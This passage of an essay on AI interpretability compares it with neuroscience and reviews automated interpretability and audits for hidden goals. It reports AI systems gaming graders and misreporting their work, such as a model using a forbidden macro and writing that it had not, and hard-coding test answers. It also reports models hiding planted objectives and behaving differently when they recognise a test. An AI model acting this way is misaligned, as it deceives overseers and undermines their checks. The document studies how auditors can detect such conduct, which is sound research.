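The fruit fly is a more encouraging case. Its connectome, published in 2024, covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turned it into a very simple simulation. Each signal from one neuron to another raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage in proportion to the number of contacts between them. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Otherwise, the voltage drifts back towards its resting level. The researchers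 took nearly all the settings from earlier work and adjusted only one, the effect of a single contact.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron in the simulation, one type at a time, and noted whether the neuron that lifts the proboscis fired. They then activated the same types with light in real flies.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
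|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Simulation predicted none | 4 | 91 |

The simulation was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no extension" would have been right 87 percent of the time. The more impressive result is that the simulation found 10 of the 14 types that do cause extension and wrongly predicted extension for only one other type. Over all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, including some about how flies groom their antennae, 91 percent were correct. Excluding the 106 in the table, 84 percent were correct.

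The predictions depended on the real wiring. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made the proboscis neuron fire in only one of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 before the shuffle. The simulation also predicted that activating one group of taste neurons, which researchers had thought attracted flies to food, would suppress feeding, and in real flies it did.

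Some of the errors have simple explanations. Neurons in the simulation are silent until something activates them, so a neuron that works by suppressing an inhibitory neuron has no effect. The simulation also leaves out the kind of chemical signalling that Randi and colleagues found in the worm. Shiu and colleagues expect it to do badly where either limitation matters much.

For an interpretability researcher, though, a working simulation is only a starting point. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, describes a simulation like this as "a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics in a single state". Anyone with a copy of a language model already has something better, because they can run the model itself. More relevantly, Shiu and colleagues then silenced neurons in the simulation one at a time and found the few that mattered for each behaviour. In the grooming circuit, these included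 members of every group of neurons that earlier experiments had found to be important. The method worked well because they were studying a short route from a known sense to a known movement. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is planning to deceive someone has no such clear start and end points.

### Donkey Kong transistors

Missing data could explain why researchers do not understand either animal better. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by applying neuroscience's standard methods to a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, accurately enough for a simulation to run the original software. Jonas and Kording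 treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They could record everything in the simulation and change any part of it.

Neuroscientists often learn what a part of the brain does by seeing what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording tested each transistor in the same way, forcing it permanently on and checking whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200, and stopped only one for 186 (the published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors).

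Each of those 186 transistors belongs to a circuit that does something simple, such as adding two binary digits, and any program can use that circuit. A transistor can be necessary for only one game because that game happens to need a certain operation before its first frame and the others do not. The chip has no transistors specialised for Donkey Kong. Yet if damage to some brain cells stopped one behaviour and left two others intact, a neuroscientist might well conclude that the cells were specialised for that behaviour. The finding that a transistor is necessary for only one of the three games is true, but it is a poor guide to what the transistor does and probably would not carry over to a fourth game.

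The other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, just as some visual neurons respond to brightness, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections found several types of transistor, though the chip has only one. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but they were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

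Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors as a combination of six patterns. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. Both signals are important, but someone who knew only this would have little idea how the chip computes anything.

Of the three cases, this one matters most for AI because researchers had complete access to the chip. The chip also behaves the same way every time and has far fewer parts than a brain. Some of the methods used on it closely resemble those of interpretability. Interpretability researchers remove parts of a network to see what fails, collect the inputs that most activate a feature, and use sparse autoencoders to describe activity as a sum of patterns. A feature whose removal stops one behaviour could still not be specific to that behaviour,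 just as the transistors whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong were not specific to that game.

The study does not show that these researchers are unable to understand the chip. Jonas and Kording applied each method in a standard way and did not use the results to design a better experiment. They recorded only the first moments of each game, so their data left out much of what the chip can do. They write that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their current approaches. They think the damage tests would have been far more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running.

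AI researchers have that kind of control, and some have used it well. Nanda and colleagues ran their small network on every possible sum. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California to test the prediction that the model's answer would change to "Sacramento". This is a stricter test than breaking a transistor to see whether a game stops, because almost any account of what the transistor does is compatible with the game stopping, while few wrong accounts of the Texas features would have predicted "Sacramento".

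### What better access supplies

Artificial networks are much easier to study than brains. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that no method has yet recorded every individual signal from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. With an artificial network, a researcher can save every activation for every input. Mapping a brain's wiring also requires killing the animal and slicing up its brain. Data on wiring and activity from the same animal are extremely rare, while an AI researcher always has both for the same network.

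Experiments on a network also repeat almost exactly, since the same input gives the same activations apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. In the worm, the response to the same stimulation varied in size and timing, and sometimes switched between excitation and inhibition. A network is also easy to copy, so a researcher can alter a thousand copies differently and compare each with the original. Randi and colleagues could activate at most about 80 neurons in each 40-minute recording, or roughly 9,000 activations across all their normal worms. Someone with a small language model can run that many experiments in an afternoon.

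One disadvantage for AI researchers is that their subject keeps changing. Developers replace a leading model within months, whereas a worm today has essentially the same nervous system as the worms of 1986, so neuroscientists can build on four decades of results.

More importantly, researchers with good access to a system still need a theory of what to look for. Jonas and Kording say that if they had known that microprocessors contain adders, they could have searched for them. Their data included every adder on the chip, but none of their methods identified one. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* makes a related point about a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. A complete description of its atoms would be accurate, but an explanation of how it works has to describe the gears. A network's weights are also a complete description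 at too low a level. Features and circuits may be the right level, but nobody has shown that they are.

An existing theory can make a system much easier to interpret. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the fly's wiring to predict that six types of cell help it see shapes, and that they represent the orientation of what is in front of it. Those predictions still needed testing, but he could make them because vision researchers had decades earlier found cells in other animals that respond to orientation. Similarly, networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number, unlike those trained to add, seemed hard to interpret until *The Discrete-Log Clock* applied a transform suited to multiplication.

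This part of the comparison should worry people who hope to interpret superhuman systems. Engineers invented the adder, so a neuroscientist who needed the idea could have learned it from them. If an AI system had developed an operation that no person had thought of, researchers would have no one to learn it from, and they might not notice it even in perfect recordings.

### Systems without shortcuts

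Some critics argue that no theory would help enough, because a complex system can be *computationally irreducible*, meaning there is no quicker way to find out what it will do than to run it through every step. The Moon's orbit is reducible, since astronomers can calculate where it will be in 50 years without simulating every day until then. These critics think that ecosystems and brains mostly lack such shortcuts, and that advanced AI systems interacting with the world will lack them too. If they are right, researchers could never reliably predict a system's behaviour in a new situation by studying its internals.

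A puzzle about whole numbers shows both the force and the limits of this argument. The rule is to halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, and then repeat with the result. Reaching 1 takes 10 steps from 26 and 18 from 28, but 111 from 27. Nobody knows a formula that gives the number of steps without working through them. Yet on average two halvings follow each tripling, and these three steps together multiply the number by about three-quarters, so anyone can predict that a large starting number will tend to shrink.

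Defenders of interpretability reply that a rough prediction like this is often all they need. A chess player weaker than AlphaZero can't predict its moves, but can safely predict that it will win. People predict one another quite well from goals and habits without knowing anything about neurons. An auditor may want to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly did in the blackmail scenario, and can find that out without predicting any of the model's sentences.

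This reply rebuts the claim that irreducibility is a general barrier. No one has shown that language models are irreducible in the relevant way, and predictability is usually a matter of degree. Even if the only way to predict a system is to run it, that matters less for AI than for ecosystems, because developers can run a model as often as they like on any input that is safe to try. They need interpretability mainly for situations they can't safely or realistically set up.

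But the number 27 is a problem for the reply, because the rough rule gets the trend right but doesn't predict the exception. Hendrycks and Hiscott make this point about AI models. They say that an explanation short enough to understand must leave out unusual cases, which are often where the danger is. They also doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph, since if that were possible, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

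That is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against a long explanation, such as Olah's imagined program the length of the Linux kernel, or a short answer to a single question. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour starting from the top, as meteorologists do when they study weather patterns rather than molecules. They prefer *representation engineering*, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. This may well be more practical than tracing circuits, but their objection still applies, because a pattern that matches honesty in most cases can also fail in unusual ones.

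Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's results, describing the returns from a decade of interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent". Their example is a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled one task, and those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Their assessment was harsh in May 2025 and is harder to defend now that Anthropic uses interpretability in its checks before release, but the example fairly illustrates how partial an explanation of a circuit can be.

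### How far to trust the comparison

A century is a poor estimate of how long AI researchers will need. Neuroscientists spent much of that time building microscopes, electrodes and ways of making neurons glow, to get a fraction of the data that AI researchers can read directly from a network. The analogy between brains and networks is also loose. Image classifiers, for instance, have come to match the monkey visual cortex less well as they have become more accurate. Slow progress in neuroscience is therefore not enough reason to expect interpretability to fail.

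The analogy also doesn't support the idea that minds become unreadable once they surpass ours, because the worm and the microprocessor are far less intelligent than the people who have struggled to understand them. That struggle is discouraging evidence that unfamiliar mechanisms are hard to understand at any level of ability, but it has no bearing on superhuman concepts.

Slow progress in neuroscience should, however, make readers doubt any plan that relies only on more data and faster tools. Jonas and Kording had complete data on a machine simple enough to teach to undergraduates, and their methods still produced results that looked like discoveries but explained very little. An interpretability method deserves more trust if it has first recovered a mechanism that its users did not know but someone else could check. The fly research also suggests that methods that reveal little about a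 system as a whole may still answer questions about one behaviour with a clear input and output.

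## Using AI systems to interpret AI systems

Interpretability would be much faster if AI systems did the reading instead of people. One person would need almost a century to label the 11.7 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, but ten thousand copies of an AI system working at the same speed would finish in under 20 hours. Larger models need the help even more. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that sparse autoencoders for Llama models with 70 billion or more weights could easily contain hundreds of millions of features to explain, if not billions.

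A common reply to the objection is *automated interpretability*, the use of AI systems to produce or test explanations of a model's internals. This reply could mean only that AI systems will analyze much more of a model than people can, or it could make the much stronger claim that they will make superhuman content understandable to people. Most experiments so far have tested only the weaker claim.

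### Explaining every neuron in GPT-2

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI made an early large-scale attempt, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much older GPT-2 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). GPT-4 read passages of text together with a neuron's activation on each token, then wrote a short explanation, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*). Using only the explanation, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The explanation's score measured how closely these predictions matched the real activations, so an explanation could not score well just by sounding plausible.

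GPT-4 explained all 307,200 neurons, and just over 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly, that GPT-4's explanations were worse than human-written ones, and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, add that scores fell for neurons deeper in the network. OpenAI was able to raise the scores by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its explanations.

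Even a high score can be misleading. Suppose a neuron is active on "stop" only when it follows "don't", and GPT-4 explains it as a neuron for the word "stop". If every test passage that activates the neuron contains "don't stop", and the randomly chosen passages don't contain "stop" at all, the explanation will predict the neuron's activity perfectly. It would wrongly predict activity on "bus stop", but the test includes no such passage. EleutherAI, an open research group, warns that scores of this kind mostly measure whether an explanation covers the cases where a feature is active, and that randomly chosen passages seldom reveal that an explanation is too broad. The problem gets worse as features become rarer and more specific.

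*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to GPT-4's explanations. The first checked whether a neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its explanation and on no others. The second checked whether changing the neuron affected the model as it should if the neuron represented the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no expected effect.

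Transluce, the laboratory that traced the 9.11 mistake, used a similar score to train a model to describe neurons. Its researchers ranked candidate descriptions by how well they predicted a neuron's activity on new text, then trained a model with 8 billion weights on the best ones. This small model wrote better descriptions than GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, and makes it much cheaper to describe millions of neurons. However, a model trained on a score will also learn to exploit whatever the score doesn't measure.

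### Asking questions about activations

Even when single neurons or features have labels, someone must still work out what they mean together. Researchers have therefore trained language models to take a model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Pan and colleagues introduced this task in 2024 as *LatentQA*. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues broadened the training in *Activation Oracles* (2025). Their oracles learned to answer questions about instructions the target model had received, to classify text, and to predict the tokens just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The researchers had the original text, so they could check every answer. Training used about a million examples, but took only ten hours on a single H100 chip for a model with 8 billion weights.

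Other tests used models with planted secrets. Each of 20 models hinted at a secret word, such as "moon", but never said it. An oracle that received a model's activations named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the oracle succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method. Karvonen and colleagues also compared the oracles with methods that do not look inside the model, such as having the model complete a sentence that begins "The secret is". These simpler methods did better on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

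An oracle could also pass some tests by reconstructing the target model's input text from the activations and answering from that text alone. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, then prompted them with only a person's name, so that the facts were in the weights and not in the prompt. Oracles for three open models answered about 14 percent of questions correctly, up from about 5 percent without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35 percent. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still describes this shortcut as a serious difficulty in evaluating oracles. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) checks a different tool by keeping the list of candidate concepts fixed and swapping in activations from elsewhere, to see whether the tool's ranking of the concepts changes.

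Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often guessed wrong and gave an answer even when they had little basis for one. On the secret words, the oracle was wrong about four times out of five.

### From numbers to English and back

A *natural language autoencoder* describes a model's activations without being asked a question, whereas an oracle answers only the questions that someone thinks to ask. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). They train two copies of the target model together. The *verbalizer* takes the activations from one layer at one token and describes them in a few short passages of English. The *reconstructor* is trained to reconstruct the activations from the English alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when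 the reconstruction is close.

If h is the original list of activations, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average over many tokens, the share of variance that the description preserves is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

A description that preserved everything would score 1, and always guessing the average would score 0. The descriptions for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

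This reward doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers started the training with summaries of text written by another Claude model, which kept the descriptions readable. They also paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

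The researchers checked individual findings by other means. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to have chosen the rhyme "rabbit" by the line break, before writing the next line of verse, as an earlier model had. The researchers edited the description of the model's activations to be about a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model. It then wrote a line ending in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it answered. This led the researchers to look for flawed training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

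The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text against the text itself, but they had no equally direct way to check claims about what the model was thinking, which are usually what an auditor wants to know.

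### What a reconstruction proves

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. A description can identify the right activations but be wrong about what they do. For example, "AlphaZero's position after move 19 of its third game" might let a reconstructor that knew the game recover the program's activations, but a person who read it would learn nothing about why AlphaZero chose its next move.

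Other results support their distinction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment with a closely related method, in which descriptions identified the right activations among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better than the describer did. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested descriptions as training continued on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. In the first 100 rounds, the descriptions improved on every test. Over the next 400, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing which mathematical technique the model had used and when a text's author had lived. Information that helps an auditor may contribute little to reconstruction, so training can remove it from the descriptions.

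The experiment with the mouse is a better test than reconstruction because its result depends on the original model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that such interventions show a causal connection, but think they don't settle how the description should be worded. They raise the same doubt about descriptions suggesting that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. As one check on these descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the prompts more realistic, and the descriptions became less common or stayed about as common. This shows that something in the activations differs between tests and ordinary use, which could be a belief about being tested or a response to artificial wording.

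Bazzani and Mossing reduced false statements by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded claims an AI judge could confirm from the text. They also tried to use the descriptions to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, but neither their improvements nor longer training helped much. They cite a finding that several tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than a transcript alone at predicting whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Perhaps the activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a better describer would not help, and auditors would have to run the model on the altered prompt.

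### An audit by AI agents

AI systems can also choose what to investigate. In the same 2026 study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted objective. That version had been trained on invented research about 52 supposed flaws in *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had then learned to exploit many of these flaws and hide this. For example, it might add chocolate to a recipe because, according to the invented research, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such flaws.

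The agent could talk to the model and form and test its own hypotheses. In some runs it could also read descriptions of the activations, look at sparse autoencoder features or search the training data. With the descriptions, it could find the root cause without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and read in the descriptions that this was a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

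In 2026 automated auditors succeeded at an alignment task by examining a model's internals, but the result has limits. When the agent could search only the documents from the model's first stage of training, which included the invented research, search worked well alone and the descriptions added nothing. The descriptions helped it find the root cause when it had all the training data and tended to search the wrong part. They did not help it find many more of the odd behaviours. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Researchers knew from earlier work where to look in this model, but an auditor of a new model might not.

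Anthropic has used the same tool on models before release. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are small reusable pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the tool's descriptions of its activations characterized the line as a way to mislead the grader. The AI-generated descriptions pointed people to something they might have missed, in terms they could immediately understand.

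Describing every token this way would take a lot of computation. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so 50,000 tokens of reasoning would produce 25 million tokens of English for one layer alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing instead describe the average activations over a stretch of text. With stretches of 256 tokens, the same reasoning would need about 200 descriptions. Averaging made it easier to detect that a model was making up facts over a long passage, but it hid a secret word that was detectable mainly at the start of an answer.

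### The AI-assisted overseer

Hubinger, writing as evhub, suggested that Olah's curve declines past human level only because the overseer is human. He proposed using an *amplified overseer* instead, usually a person working with AI assistants that each handle part of a problem. He thought it plausible that interpretability would then keep rising, or at least level off at a high point. He made the suggestion briefly and without experimental evidence.

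Using AI systems to interpret other AI systems is easy to accept if the difficulty is quantity. AI assistants could examine millions of features, compare them across models and bring the unusual ones to a person. They could also help with concepts that only lack a name, by choosing examples and teaching the concepts to people, much as chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. If a concept is too large to hold in mind, they could check the details, as a computer does in the proof of the four-colour theorem, and give the person an outline.

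However, an assistant can understand a concept that people cannot form at all, and it then can't explain that concept to them. The curve might stay high for the person and the assistants together even as the person's own understanding fell. That could still be enough for safety, since people rely on many experts whose reasoning they can't follow. But under Hubinger's suggestion, the person would have to decide whether to trust the assistants' judgment about the parts they couldn't understand themselves.

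Nobody has yet shown that automated describers can explain superhuman content. The successful descriptions covered rhymes, Russian speakers, secret words and graders, all of which people already understand. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that some neurons might represent concepts that people do not understand or have words for. The training of natural language autoencoders could hide such concepts, because it starts from a language model's guesses about another model's thinking. The verbalizer might describe the nearest familiar concept instead of the unfamiliar one.

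A summary in human words can lose what matters most. Between 20 and 40 percent of the variance in the activations is lost in translation into English, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to state it even when other methods can detect it. A defender of automated interpretability can reply that poor reconstruction at least warns people that something is missing, but ordinary errors also cause it, and a description that identifies its target without explaining it can hide the loss completely.

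### Can a weaker model explain a stronger one?

Relying on an AI interpreter also leads to a regress. An auditor needs a reason to trust the interpreter, and if that reason is another AI system's audit, the auditor needs a reason to trust that system too. Interpreters can be wrong because they lack skill, their training rewarded the wrong thing, or they misreport what they find. The regress could stop at a system simple enough that people have audited it themselves, but only if a weaker, trusted model could explain a stronger one.

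In OpenAI's study, explanations got better as the explaining model became more capable and worse as the model being explained became larger. A weak model explaining a strong one would have both disadvantages. Even the published successes involved an easier task, because GPT-4 was explaining the far less capable GPT-2. But Transluce's small describer model shows that specialised training can make up for some lack of general ability.

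Most later tools avoid the gap by using a copy of the target model as the interpreter, but a copy is no easier to trust than the original. In the audit of Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the researchers built the describer from the model under suspicion. Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that a model explains its own computations better than a different model does, so replacing the copy with a more trusted model may make the explanations less accurate.

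As a compromise, a developer could build the interpreter from an earlier version of the same model, before a stage of training that the developer distrusts. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the original models and used them, without further training, to find secrets that researchers had added afterwards. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that natural language autoencoders also worked on lightly retrained versions of their models, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model. But the secrets in Karvonen and colleagues' study were words such as "moon", which the original models had already learned. If later training introduced a new concept, the interpreter might be unable to describe it.

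A stronger model sometimes doesn't need a weaker model's internals. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group, native language or historical period. It usually did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, did much better from the text alone. Developers can use a stronger model this way to audit older and smaller ones, but they have no stronger model to audit their most capable one.

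Interventions offer a more promising way to end the regress, because people can test an explanation without trusting its source. For instance, swapping the Texas features for California's would have been just as good a test if an untrusted AI system had proposed the labels. The same approach could work for a concept that nobody understands, provided the interpreter predicts what the model will do when someone changes the relevant activations. Many correct predictions would show that the interpreter had found something real, but it might still have left out something relevant to safety, and people might still not know what the concept meant.

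### Mistakes that no one checks

Small error rates matter when a model has millions of features. Suppose people check 1,000 random labels out of 11.7 million and find no mistakes. They can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of the labels are wrong, but that still allows about 35,000 wrong labels, one of which could belong to an important feature. If an AI auditor also wrongly flags one harmless feature in a thousand, people have about 11,700 false alarms to investigate. At an hour each, that is almost six years of full-time work for one person, so people would probably hand most of the cases to another AI system.

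Mistakes can then build up from one system to the next. In the audit of the altered Haiku model, a copy of that model described the activations, Sonnet 4.6 drew conclusions from the descriptions, and Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading rules until Opus agreed with them, then used it to grade all the runs. That was reasonable in an experiment where they knew the right answer. In a real audit, nobody would know it, and each system might repeat an error from the one before.

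Fluent English may also make people less careful. Šekrst and Geld note that news reports presented natural language autoencoders as revealing models' actual thoughts. They fear that a regulator who believes this will treat a description as testimony, and the absence of a worrying description as evidence that nothing is wrong. Anthropic's researchers are more cautious in practice, reading the descriptions mainly for themes and confirming important findings by other methods. This guards against false alarms better than against omissions, because people investigate only what the descriptions mention.

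## Detecting a system's goals without understanding all it knows

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can tell that a chess engine is trying to win, even if they can't explain any of its moves. The goal takes one sentence to state, while nobody could write out everything the engine knows about positions. Some defenders of interpretability hope that an auditor could likewise find out what a superhuman system is trying to achieve, and whether it is deceiving anyone, without following its science or strategy. The system could then, they hope, be safe to use even if most of it stayed unreadable.

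The chess example is easier than a real audit, though. The engine's programmers chose its goal, and any player can recognise checkmate. Suppose someone had trained an engine to lose on purpose after one rare opening and try to win every other game. An observer could watch it win 10,000 games and conclude that it always tries to win. To find the exception, the observer would have to happen to try that opening or have a way to detect the exception inside the engine.

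The reply therefore depends on three premises. The system must represent its goal internally, not merely behave as if it had one. The goal must be separable from the system's knowledge, so that an auditor can read it without reading everything else. And people must be able to express the goal in concepts they already have.

Even simple systems differ in whether they represent the goal they appear to have. Anyone can read a thermostat's target off its dial. A moth circling a lamp looks as if it wants to reach it, but one leading explanation is that the moth is only turning its back to the light, a reflex that normally keeps it level. If so, nothing in the moth's brain represents the goal of reaching the lamp.

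### Wentworth's proposal

If the premises hold, developers might be able to change a system's goal as well as read it. John Wentworth, who developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed this in 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumes that the system has internal concepts for the things people care about and a general search process, which takes a goal as input and looks for ways to achieve it. Developers would find the concept they want the system to aim at, such as what the user intends, then find the search process and rewire it to aim at that concept. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search. It would prevent a system from learning a goal its developers didn't intend, because they would set the goal directly.

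Wentworth himself listed several difficulties. Researchers would probably have to express the target in the system's own concepts rather than find it there ready-made. They would also have to retarget the system repeatedly during training, in case a badly aimed system developed before they got to it. He didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The pointer resolution problem*, a later critique, adds that a system's concepts for what people care about might exist but be very fuzzy.

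Most objections in the comments on Wentworth's post were about the search process. One commenter argued that no model can compare an astronomical number of plans, so most of its ability must come from how it selects the few plans it considers. Changing how it chooses among those few might achieve little. Wentworth replied that many search shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a point is a useful guide whatever the destination.

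Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with shortcuts for judging which moves are likely to win. If someone wanted it to collect as many pawns as possible instead, neither those shortcuts nor its table of solved endgames would help, because the goal of winning is built into much of the engine's knowledge.

This is a bigger problem for changing a goal than for detecting one. An auditor might even find it easier to infer that Stockfish is trying to win if every shortcut favours winning, though the auditor would first have to understand some of the shortcuts. Detection can also use weaker tools. Learning only that a model is considering how to make a pathogen would help an auditor but would not help with retargeting. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an otherwise hostile critique, calls retargeting promising because it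 would not require reverse-engineering a whole model, but questions whether present methods could do it reliably against deception.

### Audits of planted flaws

To test whether auditors can find a hidden goal, researchers usually plant one, so that they know the right answer. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a language model without knowing its hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the teams discovered that the model aimed to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The result is encouraging, but it does not clearly show that the teams needed internal access. Marks and colleagues also introduced ways to get information from a model without looking inside it, such as having it write the user's next message. In a different auditing game, outside access alone was not enough to identify models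 that deliberately did badly on tests of their ability.

People cannot replay such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues automated it. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours included favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and secretly trying to make users emotionally attached. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

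The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its runs when it could only hold ordinary conversations with the target model. The best extra tool raised this to 58 percent without using the target's internals. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings of plain text, and the target continued them outside the usual chat format. Tools that used the target's activations did less well, and how much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

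| How researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained the model not to confess | Average effect of internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Examples of evasive answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations showing it | Examples of evasive answers | almost none |
| Documents describing it | Evasive answers rewarded, confessions penalised | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing it | Evasive answers rewarded, confessions penalised | −3.8 points |

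Internal access helped with some behaviours. When the planted behaviour was opposition to AI regulation, the agent found it in one of 16 runs by conversation alone and in eight with sparse autoencoder features. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that only prompted the model.

Some of the failures were the agent's fault. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might get more from the same tools. However, many of the 14 behaviours are habits, such as flattering the user, which show up in ordinary conversation more readily than a long-term goal would.

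### When a model won't explain itself

Questioning a model works well when it describes itself honestly, so a fair test of internal tools has to control how honest the model is. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, using a hidden rule that depended on between one and four of them. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might depend on how closely people are watching, whether the system keeps logs and how risky the violation seems.

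Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant facts. An AI auditor saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict others. When the explanations were honest, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanations were missing or misleading, the best internal tools, which measured how sensitive the decision was to each fact, raised the auditor's accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

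The paper also proves a limit on how much any internal tool can add. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. The best possible gain in accuracy from W is at most

√( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) ),

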